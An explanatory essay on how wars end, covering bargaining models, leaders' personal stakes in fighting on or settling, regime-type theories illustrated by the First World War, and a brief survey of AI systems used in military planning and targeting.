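# Leader Survival and National Interest in Ending Wars, and What an AI Planner Should Serve

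## How wars end and who decides

War termination is the study of how wars stop, including who offers terms, who accepts them, and why this takes weeks in some wars and years in others. In *How do wars end?*, the military historian Strachan (2026) points out that researchers have written much less about this than about how wars begin. He holds that every war ends with negotiation, even one that leads to unconditional surrender. Whether it is winning or losing, each side settles once it expects to keep or gain more that way than by fighting on.

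A person or small group makes that judgement on a country's behalf, and those people have stakes of their own. *State interest* means what the country as a whole gains or loses from a way of ending the war, and people disagree about what belongs in it. *Leader survival* means whether a leader stays in office and, after leaving it, stays free and alive. A *divergence* arises when the decision that best serves the country differs from the one that best protects its leader. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to help compare military options, so divergences also matter to the people who build these systems.

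### War as a bargain

Most political scientists who work on this start from a puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War brings deaths and expense to both sides, so once it is over, both can see that they would have preferred a deal that gave the same outcome without fighting. The puzzle is why they didn't reach that deal beforehand. Fearon thinks the usual answer, that each side expected to gain more than it would lose, doesn't solve the puzzle, because this can be true of both sides even when there is a deal they would both prefer to war.

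In his example, two governments have to divide 100 dollars. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, minus 20). Neither will accept less than 30, but every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than fighting. The 30 dollars is each side's *reservation point*, the worst settlement a decision-maker would accept instead of more fighting. The deals between the two reservation points make up the bargaining range.

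The general version puts the disputed issue on a line from 0 to 1, where country A wants an outcome near 1 and country B wants one near 0. A would win a war with probability $p$, and the war would cost the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, A prefers any settlement above $p - c_A$ to war, and B prefers any settlement below $p + c_B$. The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war therefore has width $c_A + c_B$, so it exists whenever fighting has any cost. These costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a country can expect terrible losses and still have a small $c$ if it cares enough about the issue.

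Fearon was writing about bargains before a war, but the same calculation applies to a war already under way if $p$ becomes the chance of winning from here on and $c$ the costs still to come. Lives and money already spent no longer count. As a country loses, its $p$ falls, so its reservation point should fall too, and it should come to accept terms it would have refused at the start. This baseline is useful but rough, because the stakes also change. Strachan's example is September 1914, when Britain, France and Russia promised one another not to make a separate peace. The promise held the alliance together and also enlarged what its members were fighting for.

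### Why rational governments still fight

If a better deal nearly always exists, something must stop governments from reaching it. Fearon accepts three explanations that do not assume anyone is irrational, but he rates them very differently.

**Private information** is what one government knows about its own army, plans and willingness to suffer that the other does not. In the 100-dollar example, if each side is certain it would win, war is worth 80 dollars to each, and no split of 100 gives both of them 80. Both sides have good reasons to bluff or keep quiet, so talking may not resolve the disagreement. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had far better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but telling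 the Russians would not have helped. They had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining how Japan meant to win would have made winning harder.

Fighting does reveal some of this, and Fearon notes that a government may fight partly to prove strength it could not prove with words. But a war that began over mistaken estimates should wind down once fighting has corrected them, so long wars are hard to explain this way.

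A **commitment problem** exists when both sides prefer some deal to war, but at least one would have reason to break it later and no higher authority can enforce it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers with no sheriff in town. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can believe the other's promise. States face the same problem when striking first gives a large advantage. Let $p_f$ be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and $p_s$ its chance if it waits. When $p_f - p_s$ exceeds the two sides' combined costs of war, $c_A + c_B$, no peaceful deal holds without outside enforcement, even though both sides would still prefer some deals to war. Fearon doubts that this happens often. He thinks first-strike advantages more typically narrow the range of deals that would hold, which makes other obstacles to agreement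 worse. He traces preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one, to the same inability to make a credible promise.

Commitment problems look especially relevant to ending wars, since a ceasefire gives the enemy time to rearm. France and Germany brokered the Minsk accords to calm the fighting that began in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Strachan judges that the accords satisfied neither side and left Russia "merely marking time" before its full invasion in 2022. After such an experience, a government can reasonably doubt the next agreement even if its leaders are unbiased and have no private motive to keep fighting.

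Fearon finds **indivisible issues** the least convincing explanation. Some prizes may be impossible to share, such as the throne of Spain, the immediate dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War. But governments can usually pay each other, trade concessions on other matters, take turns or draw lots. Fearon reports that Mafia families have used lotteries to hand out construction contracts and avoid fighting over them. Powell (2006) later argued that disputes over indivisible prizes are really commitment problems, not a separate explanation. A lottery with the same odds as the war would spare both sides the deaths and expense of fighting, so the only obstacle left is that the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

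Fearon thinks domestic politics often stops governments from using these devices. Eighteenth-century princes bought, sold and partitioned land, but modern leaders find that much harder, in part because nationalism makes it politically damaging at home. So the leader's own position matters even in an account that treats each country as a single decision-maker.

### Whose reservation point?

Treating a country as one person means assuming that whoever decides on war also bears its costs. Fearon knew that this was a simplification. At the start of the article he sets aside explanations in which "the leaders who order war enjoy its benefits but do not pay the costs". He adds in a footnote that he believes such mechanisms are very important in practice but does not explore them there. The article therefore doesn't show that leaders' private motives matter little, though people sometimes cite it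 as if it did.

He left out an *agency problem*, which arises when someone who decides for others (the agent) has different stakes from the people they decide for (the principal). A stockbroker who earns a fee on every trade has an agency problem with her clients. A leader has one with the country if soldiers and taxpayers bear most of the war's burden.

The 100-dollar example shows roughly what happens when one leader bears none of the 20-dollar cost of war. War is still worth 30 dollars to the country but 50 to the leader, who will turn down an offer of 40 that the country ought to take. Peace remains possible because the other side would give up as much as 70 to avoid fighting, and the leader's stubbornness may even get the country better terms. If both leaders escape the costs, the only split that neither refuses is 50–50, though Fearon points out that the range widens again if both dislike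 risk. Shifting the costs onto other people therefore narrows the range of settlements both leaders would accept but doesn't eliminate it.

A settlement can become impossible when leaders who escape the costs of war also benefit privately from fighting. Suppose that benefit is worth 10 dollars to each leader. Each now insists on 60 of the 100 dollars in dispute, so no division can satisfy both, although the two countries would still accept any split between 30 and 70. A leader who expects to lose office or life because of the settlement itself has an even stronger reason to hold out. This is the root of what political scientists call gambling for resurrection, in which a leader continues a losing war because a small chance of recovery is the only way to escape punishment.

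Private stakes can also push a leader towards peace. One who needs a quick settlement to stay in office may have a reservation point below the country's and give away too much. Nor is the public always the side that wants to stop. Strachan draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who linked passion to the people, chance to the armed forces and reason to the government. Strachan argues that these groups may become ready for peace at different times. Among Napoleon's opponents, for example, kings and emperors were willing to negotiate with him after major defeats, while from 1807 onwards peoples who had experienced French occupation fought on. The monarchs may have been protecting their crowns or sparing their countries. The bargaining model cannot be used to tell which, because it begins with a state interest that someone has already defined.

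### What armed forces use AI for

An *AI planner* is an AI system that compares courses of action in a war, including settlement, and recommends or chooses among them. The systems that armed forces have publicly described do parts of that job, mostly those close to the battlefield. The best documented is the American Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps. Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, reports that an agreement of 1 October 2026 opened it to every Marine command, and that defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. Staff across the US military's joint commands also use Maven to weigh response options, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), and the Pentagon is extending it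 to positioning forces, modelling and simulation. NATO acquired it in March 2025, as Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) notes. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes on Iran. The product closest to a planner is probably Omega, from the start-up Smack Technologies. It drafts campaign plans, sequences strikes over a month or two, and gives commanders options with the pros and cons of each. This description comes from the company's chief executive and a demonstration video, in Military Times' *Defense startup’s AI aims to make every munition count* (2026), so it is evidence of what the company offers but little evidence of what commanders rely on.

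In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) discuss the use of decision-support systems in deciding whether to start a war. These systems supply predictions or recommendations, and people make the final decision. Erskine and Miller think AI already influences that decision indirectly, through intelligence work, and they expect it to have a more direct role soon. They also warn about automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces, and about leaders who might use the machine to avoid responsibility. Requiring a person to approve the final decision may therefore be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

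As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows an AI system setting the terms for ending a war. In April 2026, US vice president JD Vance did say that Iran's first ten-point peace proposal was "probably written by ChatGPT", according to the Washington Examiner's *Vance attempts to clear up confusion around three Iran war peace proposals*. He was guessing about an opponent's document, and even if he was right, the Americans threw that draft away. The version he called much more reasonable came from talks among US, Pakistani and Iranian negotiators, according to NDTV's report of his remarks to CNN.

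Kirill Dmitriev, an envoy of Vladimir Putin, described a more ordinary use of AI at a Moscow conference in November 2026. According to TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*, he said that AI helps prepare negotiations because a user can ask it for the text of a diplomatic agreement and then ask how the text could better reflect Russia's stance. Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower* noted that he did not say whether he had done this himself, and quoted him as saying that people must check the results and cannot leave everything to AI. The user in his example asks the AI to serve Russia and also decides what Russia wants.

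Outside government, the work is mostly research and analysis. The Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news reports of each side's negotiating position to look for common ground on Ukraine. KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025), a public-radio report, describes the project, which has Pentagon funding. The lab's director said at the time that the use of AI in foreign-policy decisions was still in its infancy. Transcend, a company that works on de-escalation, uses AI for conflict analysis and leaves trust and political will to people, its founder and a colleague told WTOP News for *How AI is helping groups in conflict zones* (2026). Governments may be doing more in secret, and a negotiator who relied heavily on a chatbot's draft would have little reason to admit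 it.

A system that compared a ceasefire with another month of fighting would need an *objective*, the measure of success by which it ranks its options. Whoever wrote it would have to include a reservation point, either the country's or the leader's. When do the two differ, and which should the planner serve when they do?

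## Why a losing leader may fight on

The leader's interest and the country's differ when an outright disaster would be much worse than a poor settlement for the country but about equally bad for the leader. Suppose a war is going badly, and the leader would lose office under any terms the enemy would now accept. Say that keeping office is worth 1 to her, punishment (exile, prison or death) is worth 0, and losing office but retiring safely is worth $s$, somewhere in between. If she fights on, her side recovers with probability $p$ and she keeps office. Otherwise the war ends in disaster and she is punished.

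Settling gives her $s$. Fighting on gives her

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

so she fights on whenever $p$ is greater than $s$. Neither side of that comparison includes the soldiers who would die in the meantime or the territory the country might lose.

The value of $s$ depends on how she rates retirement and how likely she is to get one. A leader who rates a quiet retirement at 0.6, but sees one chance in three that her successors would allow it, has an $s$ of 0.2. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) compares how leaders lost office with what happened to them afterwards. About 8% of those who left under their country's normal rules suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those whom others removed irregularly, as in a coup. These figures cover leaders in general, so they don't show how losing a war changes a leader's chances. But they suggest that $s$ can be high for a leader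 who expects to lose an election and close to zero for one who expects a coup.

When a leader expects the same punishment after a modest defeat as after a crushing one, $s$ is 0, and any chance of recovery is enough reason for her to fight on. This is the purest form of gambling for resurrection. Political scientists call such punishment truncated because it can't get worse as the country's losses grow.

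### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from any real war. Settling now gives the state 40 of 100. Fighting on gives it 80 with probability $p$ and 20 otherwise, less a cost of 10 either way. Only the 80 keeps the leader in office. The state's expected result from fighting on is

$$80p + 20(1-p) - 10 = 10 + 60p$$

which is more than 40 only if $p$ exceeds 0.5. At $p = 0.2$ the state can expect 22, a little over half of what it could have by signing. A leader with an $s$ of 0 fights on anyway, since one chance in five of keeping office is better than none.

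Here is the same war under three leaders who differ only in how well they would fare after a safe loss of office.

| Value of a safe exit | Leader fights on if | State should fight on if | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s = 0$ | $p > 0$ | $p > 0.5$ | Leader fights too long when $p$ is between 0 and 0.5 |
| $s = 0.5$ | $p > 0.5$ | $p > 0.5$ | Leader and state agree |
| $s = 0.8$ | $p > 0.8$ | $p > 0.5$ | Leader settles too early when $p$ is between 0.5 and 0.8 |

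The leader's interest can therefore diverge from the state's in either direction. At $p = 0.7$ the state can expect 52 from fighting on, but a leader with a comfortable retirement ahead of her takes the 40, since she prefers a certain 0.8 to a 70% chance of 1. Few people are likely to notice this mistake, because nobody sees the recovery the country gave up.

The two thresholds agree at $s = 0.5$ only because of the numbers chosen. If the enemy raises its offer from 40 to 55, the state should fight on only when $p$ exceeds 0.75. The leader's threshold stays at 0.5 as long as a settlement at 55 would still cost her office, so she now fights too long whenever $p$ lies between 0.5 and 0.75. A better offer can therefore widen the gap between the leader's interest and the country's. Her threshold would rise only if the offer were good enough to save her job or if something raised $s$, such as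 a promise of safety that she believes.

The assumption that a recovery keeps the leader in office was also strong. Goemans points out that Winston Churchill, Bülent Ecevit of Turkey and George H. W. Bush all lost elections after winning wars. If a recovery is worth only 0.7 to the leader, she fights on when $0.7p$ exceeds $s$, which makes her readier to settle. But if $s$ is 0, she still fights on, because $0.7p$ is above zero even when the chance of recovery is small.

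### Choosing a riskier war

Besides deciding whether to continue a war, a leader has some control over how risky it is. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey 2008) models that choice. Its leaders care only about staying in office, which is again worth 1, with removal worth 0. To stay, a leader needs the backing of at least half of a group of supporters, and a better outcome in the war makes each supporter more likely to give it. Although nobody in the model likes risk for its own sake, a leader heading for a result just short of what the supporters demand will look for a gamble, while one who is comfortably past that point will avoid it.

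Suppose the leader has 1,000 supporters, and each backs her with a probability equal to the war's result on a scale from 0 to 1. A certain result of 0.4 brings her about 400 backers and almost no hope of survival. An even chance of 0.2 or 0.6 has the same average result for the country, but gives her about one chance in two of staying. A general can create that kind of risk by moving troops from one part of the front to attack elsewhere, which makes it easier for the enemy to break through the weakened part.

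The winning side could prevent the gamble by offering the losing leader better terms than the battlefield alone would justify. In Goemans and Fey's model, the winner does this only if the war's outcome matters more to its own supporters than to the loser's. Otherwise it prefers to let the loser gamble. They think this happened in the First World War in the winter of 1916–17. German leaders doubted they could win by ordinary military means, and on 9 January 1917 they chose unrestricted submarine warfare, knowing it would probably bring the United States into the war. British leaders knew about the submarine danger, but they were confident of eventual victory and set out terms they knew Germany would refuse.

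Goemans and Fey offer this to show that their mechanism operated in one important case. They say a statistical test would need unusually detailed information about what leaders expected and wanted. A single well-chosen case can't show how often leaders behave this way.

### Why a public would punish defeat

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, explained why a public may have little choice but to punish leaders for defeat, even if this makes them gamble. In their model, a public wants its leader to fight when that is wise and otherwise to stay out, but the leader knows much more than the public about how a conflict is likely to go. The leader may also be adventurous or timid by temperament, which the public cannot observe directly. After a lost war, people can't tell whether the leader chose badly or had bad luck, so they have to decide whether to keep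 the leader based on how the war turned out.

Dismissing leaders after failed wars is a reasonable rule, as some invented numbers show. Suppose justified wars succeed 60% of the time and reckless ones 30%, and leaders start equal numbers of each. Out of 100 wars of each kind, 40 justified and 70 reckless ones fail, so about 64% of the failures were reckless, compared with a third of the successes. A public that follows this rule mostly dismisses the right leaders, but about 36% of those it dismisses made a sound decision. Downs and Rocke count this as a loss on both sides, because the public may throw out an effective leader, and a well-meaning leader may lose office after making the best possible decision in a difficult case.

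Leaders who expect to lose office if they lose a war can be too cautious about entering one. For example, a leader who is secure in office might be able to fight a war that has a 60% chance of success and would be well worth fighting from the country's point of view. She is certain to keep her office if she stays out, but has only a 60% chance of keeping it if she fights. She will stay out unless the public also punishes inaction or she cares enough about the country to take the risk.

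Once a war has begun to go wrong, the same rule pushes the leader the other way. She can now expect dismissal if she stops, so she has a reason to continue a war that, in Downs and Rocke's account, a well-informed public would end. Before the war she had a secure job to protect, but now she has almost lost it, and fighting on gives her a chance to keep it. Downs and Rocke see no solution without a drawback, because the punishment that leads her to gamble also deters leaders from reckless wars. A public that forgave every leader who settled would encourage more of those wars.

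Goemans and Fey observe that voters would do better if they could commit to not punishing a leader who starts from a losing position. But once the bad result arrives, voters have no reason to keep that leader, and the leader knows it. Unlike Downs and Rocke, Goemans and Fey assume that everyone has the same information. If they are right, a better-informed public wouldn't by itself stop leaders from gambling on continued war.

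Ashworth and Ramsay (2022), in *The accountability of politicians in international crises*, asked what rule for keeping or removing leaders citizens would choose if they could fix it in advance. In their model, a leader can leave things as they are or demand more from a rival state, after which the two countries settle or fight. Under the best rule, a leader who makes a demand and then settles always fares worse than one who never made a demand. If the cost of war would be low, citizens should reward settling more than fighting, because their leader doesn't feel the full cost of fighting. If it would be high, they should punish settling more than fighting, which strengthens their leader's bargaining position and, in the model, always leads to peace.

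Ashworth and Ramsay even found that citizens could gain by rewarding a leader who loses a war. The reward insures a leader with poor prospects against defeat, which makes the leader more willing to fight, so the other side offers more to avoid a war. They don't put much weight on this result, because in their model nothing the leader does affects who wins. In a real war, a leader rewarded for losing would have less reason to fight well. The model also deals with crises before a war, so it doesn't directly apply to a war that a country is already losing.

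### Measuring the gap

*Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) measures how a leader's stakes in a war differ from the country's. *Political bias* is the leader's share of the country's gains from war divided by the leader's share of its losses. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the country would. A ruler who keeps much of the plunder, or a general who gains power from victory, has a bias above 1. A leader who puts extra weight on the losses has a bias below 1, and the paper's example is a democratic politician who fears she will lose office if her country is defeated.

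In the model, the leader of country $j$ wants to attack country $i$ when

$$B\,p\,G\,w_i > [C + (1-p)G]\,w_j$$

where $B$ is the leader's bias, $p$ is the chance of winning, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the two countries' wealth. War destroys a fraction $C$ of each side's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction $G$ of what the loser had. Suppose both countries have 100, the odds are even, war destroys 10 on each side, and the winner takes 40. The expected gain is 20. The expected loss is 30, made up of the certain 10 and half of the 40. A leader with a bias of 1 stays at peace, and only one with a bias above 1.5 wants war.

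If both leaders have a bias of 1, at most one of them wants to fight, and the other can always prevent the war with a payment, provided that something enforces the deal. If the biases are large enough, no payment works. Large biases are therefore one answer to Fearon's puzzle that doesn't require bad information or broken promises. *The Reasons for Wars*, a survey by Jackson and Morelli (2009), lists agency problems as a separate cause of war alongside Fearon's three.

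The ratio also fits the worked example. Compared with settling at 40, fighting on leaves the state 30 better off if it succeeds (80 less the cost of 10) and 30 worse off if it fails (20 less 10). The leader gains $1 - s$ if it succeeds and loses $s$ if it fails, so her bias is $(1-s)/s$. This is 1 when $s$ is 0.5 and 0.25 when $s$ is 0.8, and it grows without limit as $s$ approaches 0. The same ratio therefore describes both the leader who fights too long (above 1) and the one who settles too early (below 1).

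A bias above 1 isn't always bad for the country, since a stubborn leader can win better terms. Jackson and Morelli show that when countries can make payments to avoid war, at least one of them does best by choosing a biased leader, as long as the bias isn't strong enough to cause wars the country doesn't want. If countries choose their leaders before they know how strong the other side is, some of those choices lead to war. So a leader who holds out for more than the country's own reservation point may be doing what the country chose her to do.

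### Mistakes, patriotism and elites

A leader may simply be wrong about $p$. In the worked example, a loyal leader who thinks the chance of recovery is 0.6 when it is really 0.2 fights on, and to an outsider she looks just like a gambler. Better intelligence would stop her, but it wouldn't stop a leader with an $s$ of 0, who would fight on even at 0.02. A leader with an $s$ of 0.3 would settle if she had an accurate estimate of 0.2, but would keep fighting if her generals gave her an inflated 0.4. Mistakes and private motives can therefore work together, and a leader who wants to continue has some reason to believe the inflated estimate.

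Many leaders also care about their country. Suppose a leader with an $s$ of 0 values keeping office as much as a 100-point improvement in the state's result, which is the whole amount at stake in the worked example. She fights on whenever $p$ exceeds about 0.19, so at 0.2 she narrowly chooses to fight. If she values office at 50 points, her threshold rises to about 0.27 and she settles at 0.2. Caring about the country moves her threshold closer to the state's 0.5, but it approaches 0.5 only as her concern for office becomes negligible by comparison.

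Legacy is harder to deal with. A leader who can't bear to go down in history as the one who surrendered may have a low $s$ even if her retirement would be safe, and she then gambles just as a leader who fears prison does. But if $s$ can include anything a leader might care about, the theory can explain any decision after the fact and rules nothing out. Jackson and Morelli warn that rational explanations in general have content only if there is some natural way to say in advance what the decision-maker stands to gain and lose. That is easier to do for office, liberty and life than for reputation.

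The enemy can also make settling more politically damaging for a leader. Trager (2024), in *A Preference for War*, argues that hostile language from foreign leaders makes a compromise look imposed from abroad, which gives domestic leaders a political reason to prefer war. Threats meant to hasten surrender may therefore lower $s$ and prolong the war.

A leader rarely decides alone, and the people around her may have as much to lose. In Germany in 1916, according to Goemans and Fey, generals, industrialists and intellectuals warned against an "insufficient peace" that would give the people nothing for their sacrifices except higher taxes. The old elite wouldn't accept political reform, so it needed land and war indemnities to satisfy the working class. Some workers' organisations wanted those gains too. Replacing the leader would have changed little, because a successor from the same circle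 would have faced the same threat.

Elites can also deter a leader who wants peace from making it. Goemans argues that officers who performed badly in a lost war can expect their careers to end, and that the army may fear the restrictions a victor would write into a treaty. Some officers may therefore attempt a coup to block or overturn the peace, gambling for the resurrection of their own careers. A leader who would be safe after losing an election may not be safe from these officers, and if she expects a coup, her $s$ falls towards 0 before she signs a peace.

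## How the form of government changes the punishment for defeat

Losing office is much safer for leaders in some countries than in others, because countries remove their rulers in different ways. Goemans built a theory of losing wars on this difference in *Fighting for Survival* (2000) and applied it at length to the First World War in his book *War and Punishment* (2000).

### Three regimes and three fates

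Goemans sorts governments into democracies, dictatorships and, between them, *mixed regimes*, which shut many people out of power but can't fully repress them. After a war, a leader may keep power, lose it, or lose it and then be exiled, imprisoned or killed. Goemans asks which of these fates is likely after a moderate defeat and which after a disastrous one.

After a moderate defeat, a democratic leader will probably lose office, but little else happens to her. A dictator can repress the anger that follows such a defeat, so she has a good chance of staying in power, and only a disastrous defeat puts her in serious danger. The leader of a mixed regime has demanded sacrifices from people who have no share of power. She isn't strong enough to silence them, and they have no election in which to replace her peacefully. In Goemans's account, she is the only one of the three who is likely to lose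 power and suffer further punishment whether the defeat is moderate or disastrous.

On the scale used earlier, where keeping office is worth 1 and punishment 0, a modest settlement is worth close to 1 to the dictator, $s$ to the democrat and close to 0 to the leader of a mixed regime. Only the mixed-regime leader gains from fighting on however low the odds of winning. So the most repressive rulers should behave like elected ones, and mixed regimes should be the most likely to prolong a losing war. Goemans expects democracies to pull out quickly to satisfy their voters, and autocracies to do the same to deny their internal enemies an opening.

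He also found that wars in which the losing side had a mixed regime lasted longer than other wars, and that more soldiers died in them on both sides, as one would expect if leaders of such regimes gambled. But a long war may itself push a democracy towards a mixed regime through emergency powers and censorship, in which case the length of the war explains the regime and not the reverse. Mixed regimes may also have fought over larger stakes, or against enemies they had less reason to trust.

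### How leaders fall and what follows

The theory depends on what happens to leaders after they lose office, and Goemans later collected data on 2,130 leaders who held power in 164 countries between 1919 and 2003. Within a year of losing office, 14% had gone into exile, 8% had gone to jail and 5% had died violently. Most of the danger comes with irregular removal, usually by coup, revolt or assassination. Of the leaders removed this way, 41% went into exile, 22% went to prison and 18% died. Goemans stopped counting after a year to avoid including punishment for things leaders did after leaving office. This leaves out punishments that followed slow trials, so the true shares are probably somewhat higher.

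Goemans estimates that a parliamentary leader who came to office by the normal rules and stayed at peace had about a 5% chance of irregular removal within five years. The figure is about 14% for an autocrat and about 23% for the leader of a mixed regime. Parliamentary leaders lose office far more often overall, but mostly by regular means.

Defeat raises these risks. The table gives his estimates for leaders who came to power irregularly, comparing those who stayed at peace with those who started a war in their first year and lost it.

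| Chance of irregular removal within | Mixed regime, at peace | Mixed regime, lost a war | Presidential democracy, at peace | Presidential democracy, lost a war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 37% | 6% | 15% |
| 3 years | 25% | 54% | about 10% | 24% |
| 5 years | 33% | 62% | about 14% | 29% |

By the fifth year, defeat has added 29 percentage points to the mixed-regime leader's risk and about 15 to the president's. But it multiplies both risks by nearly the same factor, about two and a half in the first year and about two over five years. The mixed-regime leader is in more danger after defeat mainly because her risk was already higher. When Goemans analysed the regime types separately, defeat in war raised the risk of irregular removal for all of them. The regimes therefore differ in degree, and less sharply than the three-way scheme suggests.

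These figures also clearly show that punishment isn't truncated for a leader deciding whether to *start* a war, because losing one roughly doubles her risk over five years. Goemans says this refutes the logic in Downs and Rocke, who assume that a leader already in trouble will be no worse off for fighting and losing. It is less of a problem for his own theory, because a leader who is already losing can no longer choose peace without defeat. Her choice depends on whether a moderate defeat brings the same punishment as a disastrous one, and the estimates can't settle that because they put all lost wars together. Losing an international crisis without a war added only about four points to a mixed-regime leader's five-year risk, so punishment clearly rises with severity somewhere between a lost crisis and a lost war.

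### The First World War

Germany in 1914 closely fits the definition of a mixed regime. Adult men could vote for the Reichstag, the national parliament, which had to approve the budget. But the emperor appointed the chancellor, and the Reichstag couldn't dismiss him. Prussia, by far the largest state, weighted votes by the tax each man paid, which kept landowners and industrialists in control there. The Social Democrats had been the largest party in the Reichstag since 1912 but had no part in the government, although their voters made up a large share of the army. The regime therefore had no peaceful way to give returning soldiers a share of power without giving up its own, which is why the German elite feared the "insufficient peace" described earlier.

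Under the bargaining model, a country should ask for less as its prospects get worse. In September 1914, when victory in France looked close, the office of the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, drew up a programme that would have made Belgium a dependent state, taken iron-ore districts from France and put Germany at the head of a European economic bloc. The advance failed within days. In November the army's chief of staff, Erich von Falkenhayn, told Bethmann Hollweg that Germany couldn't defeat Russia, France and Britain as long as they stayed together. Yet in April 1917 German civilian and military leaders agreed on a new list of annexations in the east and west.

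In Goemans's theory, a leader who would be punished for a modest peace will accept only terms good enough to satisfy the people who would punish her. Those people expect more with every month of sacrifice. Her reservation point, the least she will accept, can then rise while the country's is falling, leaving no terms that both she and the enemy would accept. Emperor Wilhelm II tried to offer Germans reform as well as land, and promised at Easter 1917 to change the Prussian voting system after the war, but conservatives in the Prussian parliament resisted. In November 1918 he abdicated and fled to the Netherlands. Erich Ludendorff, who had directed the army's strategy for two years, left for Sweden in disguise.

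Russia had a tsar, Nicholas II, and an elected assembly with little power. Goemans argues that German and Russian leaders kept fighting a war they knew they were losing because of what they expected to happen to them after losing office, not because of the general risk of losing it. That risk was also high in Britain and France, where H. H. Asquith lost the premiership in December 1916 and French governments changed four times during the war. But Asquith remained a member of parliament, while Nicholas lost his throne in March 1917 and was shot with his family by the Bolsheviks the following year.

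The democracies do not test the theory well, because it is about losing wars and British leaders, as Goemans and Fey say, were confident they would eventually win. France came closer to losing. After an offensive failed in the spring of 1917, much of its army refused to attack. The government kept fighting, but it knew that the United States had just joined the war. Seeking peace could also be personally dangerous in a democracy. The French government arrested Joseph Caillaux, a former prime minister, in January 1918 over his contacts with the enemy and his support for a compromise.

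Historians can also explain German policy without the leaders' fear of punishment. Fritz Fischer, whose work in the 1960s started a long dispute among German historians, held that the country's leaders wanted large annexations from the beginning. The September programme supports him because it was written when they were confident. The timing of the 1917 list is also a problem for Goemans. The tsar had fallen a few weeks earlier and submarines were sinking British ships at a record rate, so German leaders may have asked for more because they thought their prospects had improved. Generals who wanted to hold Belgian fortresses also had a strategic reason, which was to prepare for the next war with France and Britain.

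Russia raises a different difficulty, because the Provisional Government that replaced the tsar hadn't started the war but still launched a new offensive in the summer of 1917. Its members feared losing power too, but they had also inherited promises to Russia's allies. Richard Ned Lebow, a scholar of international relations who reviewed Goemans's book, thought that one could question the overall thesis but had to take it seriously. His judgment is about right for the German case. Fear of what would follow a poor peace was well documented, but ambition and strategy also favored fighting on, so one war can't show how much of the fighting that fear caused. The theory also depends on a comparison with what would have happened to Wilhelm after a moderate defeat in 1916, which nobody can observe.

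### Do leaders lose office for losing wars?

Larger samples avoid some of these problems. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, followed 2,049 leaders between 1919 and 1999. They used hazard models, which estimate how a leader's risk of losing office at any given time depends on circumstances. Defeat in war shortened leaders' time in office in mixed regimes and autocracies. In democracies, neither victory, defeat nor a draw had a statistically significant effect.

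The weak effect of victory surprised people at the time too. *International conflict and the fate of leaders* (Chiozza and Goemans, 2011) opens with a newspaper columnist who wrote in March 1991, just after a 100-hour ground campaign won the Gulf War, that she was reasonably sure George H. W. Bush would win re-election, which he lost the following year.

In *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson (1995) had reached a different conclusion by studying leaders whose countries fought in international wars between 1816 and 1975. They found that defeat and heavy losses raised the risk of losing office for every kind of leader, including democrats. Long experience in office protected autocrats more than it protected democrats. They also found that democratic leaders chose wars with a lower risk of defeat.

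Studies disagree partly because they sample different leaders. A sample made up only of leaders who fought wars can show whether losers fare worse than winners, but not whether they fare worse than leaders who stayed at peace. Chiozza and Goemans compared leaders at war with leaders at peace, which is closer to the choice a leader faces. Their result for democracies is still easy to overread because democracies rarely lose wars. The estimate rests on few cases, so a real effect could fail to reach statistical significance. Other researchers have replied that democracies do punish the leaders who were responsible for the war, and an average over all leaders in office could hide that.

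A more serious problem is selection, since leaders don't enter wars at random. Suppose democratic leaders know that voters will remove them for a defeat, and so fight only when they are almost sure to win. The few who lose will mostly have been unlucky, and voters may forgive bad luck. The data would then show little punishment, even though fear of punishment kept those leaders out of wars they were less sure of winning. Selection can also make the punishment look larger than it is. A ruler who expects a coup may start a war to prevent it, lose, and then fall to the coup she expected, and an analyst might blame the defeat.

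Goemans has a partial answer. If leaders avoided the conflicts whose loss would hurt them most, defeat should have little connection with irregular removal, the outcome they dread. He found a strong connection, so a simple selection explanation doesn't work. He also found that leaders who started a conflict had a lower risk of removal, which suggests that some endangered leaders chose to fight. Separating cause from effect would take a model of at least three equations, which he didn't estimate.

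A second selection effect, which gets less attention, concerns the decision to stop fighting. Leaders who expect prison after a modest peace are the most likely to refuse it, so the modest defeats that do occur come disproportionately from leaders who expected mild treatment. This makes modest defeat look safer than it would have been for the leaders who held out. Because this bias would understate the punishment, Goemans's finding that leaders of mixed regimes suffer even after moderate losses is harder to dismiss on these grounds.

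### Why some leaders concede more easily

*Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (Debs and Goemans 2010) combines two factors in a formal model of bargaining. In the model, a leader concedes more to avoid war when her hold on office depends less on the international outcome and when losing office is less dangerous.

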